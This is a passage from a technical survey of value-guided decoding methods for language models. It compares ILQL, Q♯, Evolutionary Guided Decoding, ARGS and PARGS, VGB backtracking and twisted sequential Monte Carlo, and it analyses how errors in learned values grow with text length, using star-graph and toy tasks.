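"Single-step values" means ILQL with $\tau = 0.5$, so the last two columns show what the optimistic V head adds. It made no difference on the original image task, where the human dialogues were already nearly optimal, but it helped when a new reward made those dialogues poor examples to imitate. Some of the gaps are small, and on the image tasks Snell and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for ILQL but the best of three for the single-step version. On Reddit, both methods had the same number of settings and the upvote gap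 was large.

Snell and colleagues also tested training a new policy from the same Q-values instead of adding them to the logits. A standard method for doing this scored −5.96 on the yes/no task, compared with −5.57 for steering, and its results varied about six times as much between settings. They also tested ψ-learning, a soft Q-value method that bootstraps with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and trains a network to output the steered logits directly. It scored −10.05, barely better than plain fine-tuning, and often produced incomprehensible text, though they acknowledge that more careful tuning might help. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning because it runs three transformers during training, and it runs two during decoding.

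### Distribution shift and the Q♯ recipe

A scorer trained only on base-model text may be inaccurate on the steered model's text, and training on more base-model text fixes this only slowly. Suppose guidance raises the probability of a rare token from 2% to 50% at each of three points in an answer. The steered model then produces the resulting prefix in one text out of eight, while the base model produces it in eight texts out of a million. The scorer therefore has to judge a prefix that its training data almost certainly lacked. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift.

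Zhou and colleagues address it by letting the guided policy choose the prefixes while the base model still supplies the completions. Their procedure, Q♯, runs as follows:

1. Pick a random switching point in the text.
2. Let the current guided policy write up to that point.
3. Let the base model write the rest, and record the reward.
4. Add every prefix from the switching point onwards to the training data, labelled with that reward.
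5. Retrain the scorer on all the data collected so far, and repeat.

The base model has to finish the text because the soft Q-value is an average over its completions. Prefixes before the switching point are therefore excluded from the training data, since guided tokens influenced the reward that followed those prefixes. The first round has no scorer, so the base model writes everything. In the mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 16 answers per question and discarded questions whose answers were all right or all wrong.

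The scorer learns the distribution of the final reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, this distribution is determined by the probability of success, and the loss is cross-entropy. For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the range into bins, predicting a probability for each bin and minimizing $-\log$ of the probability assigned to the bin containing the actual reward. The average of $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ can then be computed from the predicted distribution. Regressing directly on that exponential would also be valid, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the targets would be about 22,000 for a success and 1 for a failure, so rare successes would dominate a squared-error loss.

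This makes every target a fixed sample, so training needs no bootstrapping. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guided policies approach the optimal one on average as the rounds continue, provided the network can represent the true reward distribution. The proof covers a version that picks a random token at the switching point, which the practical algorithm doesn't do.

They also tested the parts of the method separately on validation problems from GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (school competition problems). The figures are percentages of problems solved with one sampled answer.

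| Change to the recipe | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all prefixes after the switch, not just the first | 80.5 → 82.3 | 64.5 → 67.4 |
| Learn the reward distribution, not the average by squared error | 81.4 → 82.3 | 65.4 → 67.4 |
| Run a second round | 82.3 → 83.5 | 67.4 → 68.5 |

The second round, meant to correct distribution shift, added only about one point, and further rounds brought no major improvement. The second round also added new training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on guided prefixes. Each validation set has roughly 750 problems, a tenth of the original training set, so one point is about eight problems. That gain could be chance, although all three changes helped on both sets.

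### Evolutionary Guided Decoding

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also collect new data with the guided policy, but let it write the whole response. In the first round, the base model writes four responses to each prompt, and a one-billion-parameter scorer learns to predict each response's reward from every prefix, using squared error as in CD-FUDGE. In the second round, the base model writes four new responses per prompt, guided by this scorer at a strength of 2, and training repeats on their rewards.

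From the second round on, the scorer therefore predicts the average reward when the guided policy finishes the text. The small tree from the theory section shows how this changes the values. Its left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and its right branch has a 5% chance of giving a reward of 1 under the base model. The last column gives the right branch's score under each recipe if the scorer learned its target perfectly.

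| Recipe | Who writes the prefixes | How later tokens enter the target | Score of the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | Base model | Reward of the base model's completion | 0.05 |
| CD-Q | Anyone | Next-token estimates, averaged under the base model | 0.05 |
| ILQL with $\tau$ = 0.9 | Authors of the dataset | Next-token estimates, weighted towards high ones | 0.32 |
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding, second round | Guided policy | Reward of the guided policy's completion | 0.28 |
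| Q♯ with beta = 0.1 | Guided policy, then base model | Distribution of the base model's final reward | 0.70 |

(The ILQL figure omits the conservatism term and the discount, and assumes a dataset with the base model's token frequencies.) One extra round is enough for Liu and colleagues' recipe to score the right branch above the left. But their ideal target, the average reward under the optimal policy, omits the KL penalty for later steering. At beta = 0.1, that target is 0.999 for the right branch, while the soft Q-value is 0.70. Suppose the left branch always gave a reward of 0.8 and the base model were equally likely to choose either branch. Steering with soft Q-values would then choose left 73% of the time. Steering with their ideal target would choose right 88% of the time, even though the extra reward there is smaller than the added KL penalty.

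The method was tested on Reddit summaries, multi-turn dialogue and instruction following. At each step, a search guided by the scorer kept the partial responses with the highest values. The average reward for summaries was 3.2 for the base model, 4.05 with a CD-FUDGE scorer, 4.25 after one round of the method and 4.3 after two. For dialogue, it was about 2.7 with CD-FUDGE, 2.8 after one round, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. Most of the gain over CD-FUDGE came from sampling four responses per prompt on summaries, and from the second round on dialogue. In instruction following, the full method won 26.0% of comparisons after correcting for response length, the highest rate of the methods tested.

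The search optimized for the same reward model that supplied the scores, so an outside judge is a useful check. GPT-4 preferred the two-round method's dialogue responses to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for CD-FUDGE and 72.5% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common fine-tuning method. The two-round method used an estimated half of DPO's training computation but eight times CD-FUDGE's, consistent with taking four samples in each of two rounds, so the comparison with CD-FUDGE is not at equal training computation. *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, the 2025 preprint by Liu, Li and colleagues, credited the extra samples with reducing noise in the value estimates, while the 2026 version stresses that they cover more of the possible texts. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

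Another experiment suggests that coverage does matter. Liu and colleagues trained one scorer on responses from a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another on responses from an uncensored variant, using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The uncensored variant gave safe answers 65.3% of the time on its own, 81.0% with the first scorer and 86.2% with the second. Even the safety-trained model did slightly better with the scorer trained on uncensored responses, at 97.5% against 96.1%, though on 200 test prompts the difference is about three answers. The researchers suspect that the scorer learned more from the uncensored responses because they were more varied.

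### One output per token or one candidate at a time

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a scorer that reads one candidate at a time, like Han and colleagues', would need 128,000 passes per generated token. CD-Q and ILQL instead return values for the whole vocabulary in a single pass, and their scorers can use the architecture of an ordinary language model.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs on the same validation sets after one round. Scoring one candidate at a time solved 67.4% of the MATH problems and 82.3% of the GSM8K problems, against 66.4% and 81.4% for scoring all tokens at once. They suggest that the single-value scorer does better, despite having slightly fewer parameters, because it does more computation for each candidate and can process it through all its layers, whereas the other design has to predict the effects of every token from the prefix alone. The gaps are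 about one point, so they are weak evidence for the design that needs more computation.

Two measures keep that design's computation manageable. The first is the usual one of scoring only a shortlist of the base model's top-ranked tokens. In preliminary tests, Zhou and colleagues found that scoring only the top 20 gave similar results to scoring the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues give the remaining tokens the value of the current prefix, which treats them as average. A good token that the base model ranks too low for the shortlist is never scored, so its Q-value can't boost it.

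The second measure is to score the whole shortlist in one pass. Zhou and colleagues feed the scorer the prefix followed by all 20 candidates. They change the attention mask, which controls the positions each token can draw information from, so that each candidate can use the prefix but not the other candidates. Each candidate's value is therefore exactly what a separate pass would give. The pass still does the arithmetic for 20 tokens. When a server handles few requests at once, this adds little time, because loading the network's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. On a busy server, the extra arithmetic adds more time.

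Ordinary reward models also require a lot of computation when used to steer text, because they score one text at a time. They learn only from finished texts, so their scores for partial texts can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' dialogue test, using the reward model directly as the value scorer gave a result of 2.1, well below CD-FUDGE's 2.7. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Their reward model scores every possible next token in a single call. They train it on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, with a loss that raises the preferred text's score, so that the model favours the token leading to the best continuation.

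### Guiding less often

The software can also run the scorer less often. Liu and colleagues applied the correction only at every second or fourth token and found rewards at least as high as with guidance at every token, for the same KL divergence. Guidance at every token took 2.7 times as long as guidance at every fourth token on summaries, and 4.4 times as long on dialogue. Running the scorer a quarter as often can't make generation more than four times as fast, so something else, such as response length or the implementation, must have contributed to the dialogue figure.

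Blockwise guidance changes the procedure more. The base model samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, the scorer rates each resulting prefix, and the software keeps the best one and repeats. The scorer never alters the base model's token probabilities, and $K$ and $M$ replace beta as the controls on strength. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound on the KL divergence for a response of $L$ tokens:

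$$\Big(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\Big\lceil \frac{L}{M} \Big\rceil$$

With four candidates, blocks of 32 tokens and a 128-token reply, the bound is about 2.5. If a block covers the whole reply and the scorer returns the true reward, the method becomes best-of-$K$. With shorter blocks, a user can see the first part of the reply after one block instead of waiting for $K$ complete replies.

| Way of applying the scorer | Base-model tokens generated per token kept | Scorer passes per token kept |
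|---|---|---|
| All vocabulary entries at once | 1 | 1 |
| 20 candidates, one at a time | 1 | 20 |
| 20 candidates in one pass | 1 | 1, with 20 candidate positions |
| 20 candidates in one pass, every fourth token | 1 | 1/4 |
| Blockwise, 4 blocks of 32 tokens | 4 | 1/8, with 32 positions each |

Blockwise guidance thus moves most of the computation from the scorer to the base model. This is a disadvantage when the base model has 70 billion parameters and the scorer has one billion, unless the hardware can generate the candidates in parallel.

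### Corrections without a value scorer

A fixed logit bias needs no second network. It adds one number $b(a)$ to the logit of each token $a$ and uses the same numbers at every prefix. The bonuses that An and colleagues give to style words are close to this. It requires only one addition per token, and it can make some words more common and others rarer throughout a text.

A fixed logit bias for each token can't express a preference that depends on context. It changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by the same factor at every prefix, so it can match the soft rule only if the difference between their soft Q-values is also the same at every prefix. Suppose a model sees "2 + 2 =" and "2 + 3 =" equally often, and gives "4" and "5" a probability of one half each in both cases. Any bias towards "4" raises accuracy on the first sum exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on the second,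 so the average stays at 50%. An accurate value scorer could bring it close to 100%.

Adding a vector to the last hidden state is more flexible. The hidden state $h(s)$ is the list of numbers that the final layer computes from the prefix, and the model multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ to get the logits. Adding a vector $v$ just before this multiplication gives

$$W\big(h(s) + v\big) = W h(s) + W v$$

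The second term corrects the logits. If $v$ is the same for every prefix, the correction is a fixed logit bias with fewer adjustable numbers, and it fails on the two sums in the same way. The correction can depend on context if a small network or a search chooses a new $v$ for each prefix.

Even then, $v$ can't set every token's score separately, because the correction for a token is the product of $v$ with that token's row of $W$. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If one token's row is exactly halfway between those of two others, its correction is also halfway between theirs, so no choice of $v$ can make it larger than both. A value scorer with a separate output for each candidate doesn't have this limit.

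Fine-tuning that leaves the output matrix unchanged has the same restriction, because it too can only change the hidden state. A vector chosen freely at each prefix could therefore reproduce the next-token probabilities of any model fine-tuned this way. Choosing the vector is the harder problem, because a small network that sees only $h(s)$ can use only the information the base model kept in its last layer. A separate value scorer instead processes the whole prefix again.

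## Theory: how errors in the learned values grow with length

Tokenwise guidance uses the value scorer's estimates at every step, so errors too small to matter for one token can add up over a long text. The damage depends on how the errors differ between candidate tokens and on whether the decoding method can revise earlier choices.

### Reward models applied to unfinished text

Some methods score candidate tokens with a reward model trained only on complete answers. One is ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe and criticize in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. For each candidate token, ARGS runs the reward model on the prefix with that token appended, divides the score by beta and adds the result to the token's log-probability.

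The reward model's training on human comparisons minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This loss depends only on the scores of complete answers, so Rashid and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 1 that a reward model can minimize it while giving prefixes arbitrary scores. For example, the model could score every unfinished text as zero and still rank complete answers perfectly. ARGS would then generate text exactly as the base model does until the last token.

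The theorem describes what the loss permits, and a trained network may behave differently. For example, a network that recognizes rude answers will probably react to half of a rude answer too. To check this, Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete summaries but on only 43–50% of those cut short, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

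Their remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both answers in a pair to the same length and labels the beginning of the preferred answer as the winner. They state in Lemma 2 that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that an answer starting with one beats an answer starting with the other.

This can't always hold. Suppose completions of prefix A always have a reward of 0, completions of prefix C always have a reward of 1, and completions of prefix B have a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability. B wins half its comparisons with A and about half with C, so its score should equal both of theirs. But C beats A 73% of the time, which requires C's score to be 1 higher than A's. These scores also differ from soft Q-values. At beta = 1, B's soft Q-value is 9.3, far above A's 0 and C's 1,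 because later guidance could avoid B's bad completions.

Theorem 3 of Rashid and colleagues identifies the policy that results from a prefix-trained reward model. For each length $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the base model's distribution over prefixes of $i$ tokens, reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This is the optimal policy for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if every text stops after $i$ tokens. The steered policy then satisfies

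$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \frac{\pi_i(sa)}{\pi_{i-1}(s)}$$

This ratio would be the correct next-token probability if both distributions described the beginnings of the same complete texts. In general they don't, because summing $\pi_i(sa)$ over the last token need not give $\pi_{i-1}(s)$. The steered policy therefore mixes the objectives of two different RLHF policies at every step. Rashid and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, since the exact probabilities require a sum over all possible completions. A scorer trained to predict soft Q-values can instead approximate that sum.

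They compared the methods on 100 prompts per task, using a separate reward model to score the complete answers. The table gives average rewards.

| Task and base model | Base model | CD-FUDGE | ARGS | PARGS, always taking the top token | PARGS, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
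| UltraFeedback instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

PARGS with sampling scored higher than ARGS and CD-FUDGE by a statistically significant margin on summaries and instructions, but its lead on dialogue was not statistically significant. ARGS took the top token at each step, so the fairest comparison is with the version of PARGS that did the same. That version scored about 0.5 higher than ARGS on summaries and 0.2 higher on instructions, but no higher on dialogue.

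On summaries, ARGS also scored far above CD-FUDGE, even though CD-FUDGE learns values for prefixes. The reward model's scores for unfinished summaries were therefore probably informative, despite the theorem. In Liu and colleagues' dialogue test, CD-FUDGE scored above ARGS, so how well a reward model scores prefixes seems to depend on the model and the task.

### A bias repeated at every token

Training on prefixes with the right target still leaves small errors. Let $W(s)$ again be the average weight of the base model's completions of $s$, which equals $\exp(V(s)/\beta)$ for soft values. Let $\hat W(s)$ be the learned estimate, and suppose it is always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of $W(s)$. Then the error in the soft Q-value is at most $\beta\log(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1.

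Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter alphabet to show how such errors build up. The base model writes $L$ letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c. A text has weight 1 if it contains no c and weight 0 otherwise, so the target distribution is uniform over all length-$L$ strings of a's and b's. With $k$ letters left, a prefix without a c has a true value of $(2/3)^k$. The learned value is $1+\varepsilon$ times the true value when the latest letter is an a, and exact otherwise.

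Tokenwise guidance never picks c, but it picks a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this probability is 52.4%. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, steered | Total variation distance |
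|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The average surplus of a's is about $\varepsilon L/4$, and the standard deviation of the number of a's in the target is $\sqrt{L}/2$. The surplus is therefore about $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}/2$ standard deviations, and the distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}$ until it approaches 1. The error changes which texts the model writes, but they all still satisfy the constraint, so the average reward stays perfect.

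Growth with the square root of the length is also the worst that errors of this size can cause. At each prefix, the steered policy equals the best policy with its probabilities multiplied by error factors between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$, then rescaled. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities with a limited range, the KL divergence from the best policy is at most $\frac{1}{2}\log^2(1+\varepsilon)$ per token. Adding this up over $L$ tokens and applying Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, gives

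$$\text{distance} \le \frac{\sqrt{L}}{2}\log(1+\varepsilon)$$

Guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 for a 1,000-token text requires values accurate to about 0.6%. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general bound, $L\sqrt{2\log(1+\varepsilon)}$, that is much looser for small errors. In a version of the example with a KL penalty, a small error in the Q-value causes a loss on the whole-text objective proportional to the length times the square of the error. They state that this loss grows in proportion to the error itself, but their calculation omits the negative terms of the KL divergence.

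### Scores that arrive one token late

In the other example, the learned values are correct for the text as it was one token earlier. The base model writes $L$ digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the fraction of 1s, and beta is $1/L$, so each additional 1 multiplies a text's weight by $e$. The best policy therefore picks 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73%.

The scorer returns the value that the prefix had before its latest digit. Both candidates then get the same score, which cancels in the softmax, so the steered model has the same output distribution as the base model. It scores 0.50 on the whole-text objective, while the best policy scores 0.62, and this gap is the same at any length.

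For a 100-digit text with rewards from 0 to 1, the scorer's soft Q-values are off by at most 0.0062 at any prefix. The true Q-values of the two candidates differ by only 0.01, because one digit has little influence on the total. Together, the errors on the two candidates are large enough to erase that difference.

A late score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but it can't help choose the current one. A decoding method can use the score only if it can undo the previous choice.

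### VGB: a random walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose such a method, called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). They treat the possible texts as a tree, with the prompt at the root, longer prefixes further down and complete texts at the leaves. Ordinary decoding only moves down the tree. VGB can also move back up by deleting the latest token. At a prefix $s$, it gives each possible move a weight:

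$$\text{delete the last token: } \hat W(s), \qquad \text{append } a\text{: } \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\hat W(sa)$$

The walk stays where it is with probability one half, which ensures that it eventually settles into a stable distribution. Otherwise it picks a move with probability proportional to that move's weight. It can't delete any part of the prompt, and deletion is the only move left once the text is complete.

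With exact values, the weights for appending a token add up to $W(s)$, so the walk is equally likely to append or delete. With the late scores, it deletes with probability 65% after a 0 and 41% after a 1. It therefore removes bad digits more often than good ones, even though the scores don't help it choose which digit to append.

The walk's long-run behaviour follows from a condition called detailed balance, which requires it to cross every branch of the tree equally often in both directions. If $P(s)$ is the base model's probability of writing $s$, the share of time that the walk spends at an inner prefix is proportional to

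$$P(s)\Big[\hat W(s) + \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\hat W(sa)\Big]$$

(At the prompt, the first term in the brackets is missing.) With these shares, moves from $s$ to $sa$ and moves back both occur at a rate proportional to $P(sa)\hat W(sa)$, so they balance.

A complete text $y$ has no tokens left to append, so its share is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\hat W(y)$. If a program or reward model supplies the exact final weight, the complete texts follow the tilted distribution, which doesn't depend on the estimates at inner prefixes. If the estimate at a prefix is too high, the walk enters that prefix more often but also backs out more often, and the two effects cancel. Errors at inner prefixes affect only how quickly the walk settles and what fraction of its time it spends at complete texts.

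This generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling. If the base model is uniform and every weight is 0 or 1, $W(s)$ is the fraction of completions that satisfy a constraint, so estimating $W(s)$ is equivalent to counting those completions.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

Theorem 4.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes exact final weights and estimates within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ at every other prefix. To bring the total variation distance from the tilted distribution below $\delta$, the walk needs a number of steps of order

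$$L^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The accuracy applies only when the walk ends at a complete text, which happens with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)L)$. The software must therefore repeat the walk about $L$ times, which brings the total cost to roughly $L^3$. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces this to about $L^2$, which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect may be the limit for algorithms of this kind.

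For a 1,000-token answer, $L^2$ is a million steps, compared with a thousand for ordinary decoding, and each step requires scores for the candidate tokens. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at the first complete text it reached. This saves time, but the theorem doesn't cover walks that stop early.

If the weights of complete texts are also estimates, the walk converges to the base distribution reweighted by $\hat W(y)$ instead of the true weight. Errors of up to 10% in these estimates put the total variation distance between this distribution and the correct one at no more than 0.05, however long the text is.

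Ensuring that the estimate is accurate at every prefix is hard, so Theorem 4.2 requires accuracy only on average. At each length, the averages of $\hat W/W$ and $W/\hat W$ over prefixes from the tilted distribution must both be at most $1+\varepsilon$. The guarantee is also weaker. VGB gives every text at least $\delta/(48L(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ times its correct probability, except for texts that make up a fraction $\delta$ of the tilted distribution. The number of steps VGB takes in the proof grows as $L^5$, although Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to reduce it. The weaker guarantee is still enough to find texts with high reward by running VGB many times and keeping the best result.

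Even this average condition is stricter than what ordinary training provides, because a small squared error in $\hat W$ guarantees little when success is rare. Suppose only one 40-digit binary string is acceptable and the base model picks each digit at random. The true value of any prefix of up to 20 digits is then less than one in a million, so a scorer that returns zero for all these prefixes has almost no error on them, but it gives no help in finding the first 20 digits.

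Rohatgi and colleagues show that two other natural conditions are also insufficient. The first is average accuracy on the base model's own texts, which isn't enough because of distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues reduce this shift by collecting prefixes from the guided policy. The second is a small mean squared error in the soft Q-values, even under both the base model and the tilted distribution. Rare but large errors can make the only good continuation impossible for any decoding method to recover from the scores alone.

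### Resampling parallel texts

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the method of Zhao and colleagues, corrects earlier choices by dropping whole texts instead of deleting tokens. The software writes $K$ texts in parallel. After adding a token to each, it draws $K$ texts from this group with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear. If $q(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the software picked token $a$, the weight is

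$$\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\hat W(sa)}{\hat W(s)}$$

At the last token, the true weight of the finished text replaces $\hat W(sa)$.

The software can pick tokens from the base model, in which case the weight is simply the change in estimated value. It can also pick them by tokenwise guidance, which Zhao and colleagues prove minimizes the variance of the weights at that step. The weight before the last token is then

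$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\hat W(sa)}{\hat W(s)}$$

which is 1 at every prefix if the values are exact. With the late scores, it is 1.46 if the previous digit was a 1 and 0.54 if it was a 0. A text whose previous digit was a 1 is thus about 2.7 times as likely to survive, which restores the preference that tokenwise guidance missed. In the three-letter example, the weight after an a is lower than after a b by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, which offsets the bias towards a.

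The weights also give an unbiased estimate of the tilted distribution's normalizing constant, however poor the learned values are. But a text drawn from the final group follows the tilted distribution only approximately, and poor values may require a very large $K$ for a good approximation. Resampling can't bring back a beginning that none of the $K$ texts still has, whereas VGB can delete tokens all the way back to the prompt. For a fixed $K$, the number of base-model steps grows only in proportion to the length. In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether such methods can match VGB's guarantees.

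### When small errors do not build up

For some scorers, tokenwise guidance needs neither deletion nor resampling. Rohatgi and colleagues call an estimate consistent if, at every unfinished prefix,

$$\hat W(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\hat W(sa)$$

The exact values for any weighting of complete texts satisfy this equation, not just the true values. A consistent estimate is therefore the exact value function for the weights $\hat W(y)$ that it assigns to complete texts. Tokenwise guidance with this estimate samples from the base distribution reweighted by $\hat W(y)$, by the cancellation argument in the earlier theory section.

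If the estimate is also within a factor of $\kappa$ of the truth at every prefix, their Proposition G.4 bounds the total variation distance from the tilted distribution by $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, plus any error from the sampling procedure. The bound doesn't include the length. For errors of up to 10%, a direct calculation gives the same limit of 0.05 as for VGB with estimated final weights. Both learned scorers in the examples above are inconsistent.

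A scorer defined by a ratio of two language models is consistent by construction. Let $\tilde\pi$ be another language model, such as a fine-tuned copy of the base model, and define

$$\hat W(sa) = \hat W(s)\,\frac{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}$$

When we average this over the base model's next tokens, the base probabilities cancel. The average is $\hat W(s)$, because $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ sums to 1 over all tokens. This assumes that $\tilde\pi$ gives zero probability to any token that has zero probability under the base model. Tokenwise guidance with this scorer reproduces $\tilde\pi$.

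A regression scorer estimates the value of each prefix separately, and its loss does not require the estimates to satisfy the equation exactly. CD-Q trains each value towards the average of the next ones, but it averages expected rewards, while the decoding rule uses their exponentials. Even exact expected rewards therefore fail to satisfy the equation wherever the next tokens' values differ.

Rohatgi and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for an earlier finding that ratio-based scorers seem to guide individual tokens better than regression scorers. But a consistent scorer can still be inaccurate. Suppose we define a ratio-based scorer for the three-letter task using a language model that writes a with probability 52.4% and b otherwise. This scorer is consistent, yet it steers exactly as badly as the biased scorer in that example. Its error factor for a string of 1,000 a's is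 about $e^{46}$, so the proposition gives no useful guarantee. The error that built up during decoding is now part of $\kappa$. A ratio-based scorer avoids error growth with length only if its errors over a whole text stay small, and each additional token is another chance for the two models' ratio to be wrong.

The denominator of the ratio must also be the steered model's own probabilities. If the ratio is between two small models' probabilities and is used to steer a larger model, the base probabilities no longer cancel, and the scorer is generally inconsistent for the larger model. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by a guidance strength other than 1 has the same effect.

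## Experiments on tasks whose correct answer can be computed

In open conversation, a disappointing result may come from errors in the reward model, a base model that cannot write a good reply, an inaccurate value scorer, or a decoding rule that turns good estimates into poor choices. Researchers can rule out the first cause by choosing a task where a program computes the reward exactly. If the task is also small enough, they can work out the ideal output and trace a failure to the base model, the scorer or the decoding rule.

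### Finding a path in a star graph

Zhou and colleagues tested whether guidance can correct a base model that has learned the wrong rule. Their task, from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), is to find a path through a star graph, which has a central node with $d$ separate paths leading out of it. The prompt lists the graph's edges and names the centre and a goal node at the end of one path. The model has to write the nodes from the centre to the goal in order.

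Only the first step is difficult, because the model must find out which branch ends at the goal. A reliable method is to trace the path from the goal back to the centre. After the first step, each node has only one onward edge, so the model can look up the next node in the list.

In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. It can therefore predict every node after the first by looking up an edge, so training does little to teach it to trace the path back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. They argue that even unlimited training data wouldn't prevent it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the decisive first token then gets too little training signal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star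 Task for Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the shortcut by hiding the correct earlier tokens during training. This worked only some of the time, which supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 random graphs with their correct paths. The models solved almost all of the training graphs, but on new graphs with $d$ branches their accuracy was only $1/d$ (50% with two branches, 33% with three and 20% with five). A model would get the same score if it picked the first node at random and then followed the path correctly.

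The researchers then used another 200,000 graphs to compare ways of repairing the models. They trained the value scorers on pairs of paths, with a reward of 1 for the correct path and 0 for a wrong path that the base model had generated. They also fine-tuned the models with REINFORCE, which raises the probability of sampled answers that earn a high reward, and with DPO and its variant RPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

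| Method | Changes the base model's weights | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Q♯ | No | Near 100% |
| Controlled Decoding (CD) | No | Near 100% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | $1/d$ or lower |
| RPO | Yes | $1/d$ or lower |
| DPO | Yes | 0 on the graphs with three and five branches |

DPO failed because it lowered the probability of both the correct and the wrong paths. REINFORCE had successful examples to learn from, since even random first choices succeed once in every $d$ attempts, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn.

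Guidance can work so well here because the correct first node has a much higher value than the others. After the correct node, the base model almost always reaches the goal, so the token's value is about 1. After any other first node, the value is 0. If there are five branches with equal base probabilities and beta is 0.1, exact values give the correct node a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and each other node a weight of 1. The model then chooses correctly more than 99.9% of the time. At beta = 1, it would choose correctly only about 40% of the time.

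The calculation also explains why Q♯ and CD did equally well. Once the model has chosen the first node, the reward is practically certain, so the soft Q-value and the expected reward-to-go are the same. The star graph therefore can't show which of the two is better for guidance.

### What the star graph says about the base model's logits

On new graphs, the base model's accuracy was no higher than $1/d$, so its logits at the first step were no help in choosing the branch that leads to the goal. Its later logits were accurate because the model followed whichever path it had started. A model can therefore predict most of an answer's tokens well while its logits give no guidance on the one token that decides the reward.

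Accuracy was near-perfect on the training graphs, however, so the logits did identify the correct first node there, presumably because the model had memorized it. Whether the logits matched the values therefore depended on whether the model had already seen the graph.

Zhou and colleagues measured only the model's output, so its hidden states may still have contained information that the output didn't use. They tried three algorithms on small models, so fine-tuning might still repair the shortcut with a different algorithm or a larger model.

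It's also unclear why the scorer learned the search that the base model failed to learn. At the first node, both have to work out where each branch ends. But looking up edges doesn't help the scorer predict the reward, because the wrong paths follow the edges as correctly as the right ones. The scorer also receives labels for later prefixes, where the goal is only one or two edges away, so it may learn the search in stages. The comparison doesn't separate these possible benefits of value learning from the benefit of training a second network.

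### Three letters and hidden parities

The base model caused the failure in the star graph. Rohatgi and colleagues designed two tasks in which the base model is a simple formula, so any failure must come from the scorer or the decoding rule. They compared tokenwise guidance with VGB, their random walk that can delete tokens. Both methods used the same small network as the scorer, trained by regression on completions from the base model.

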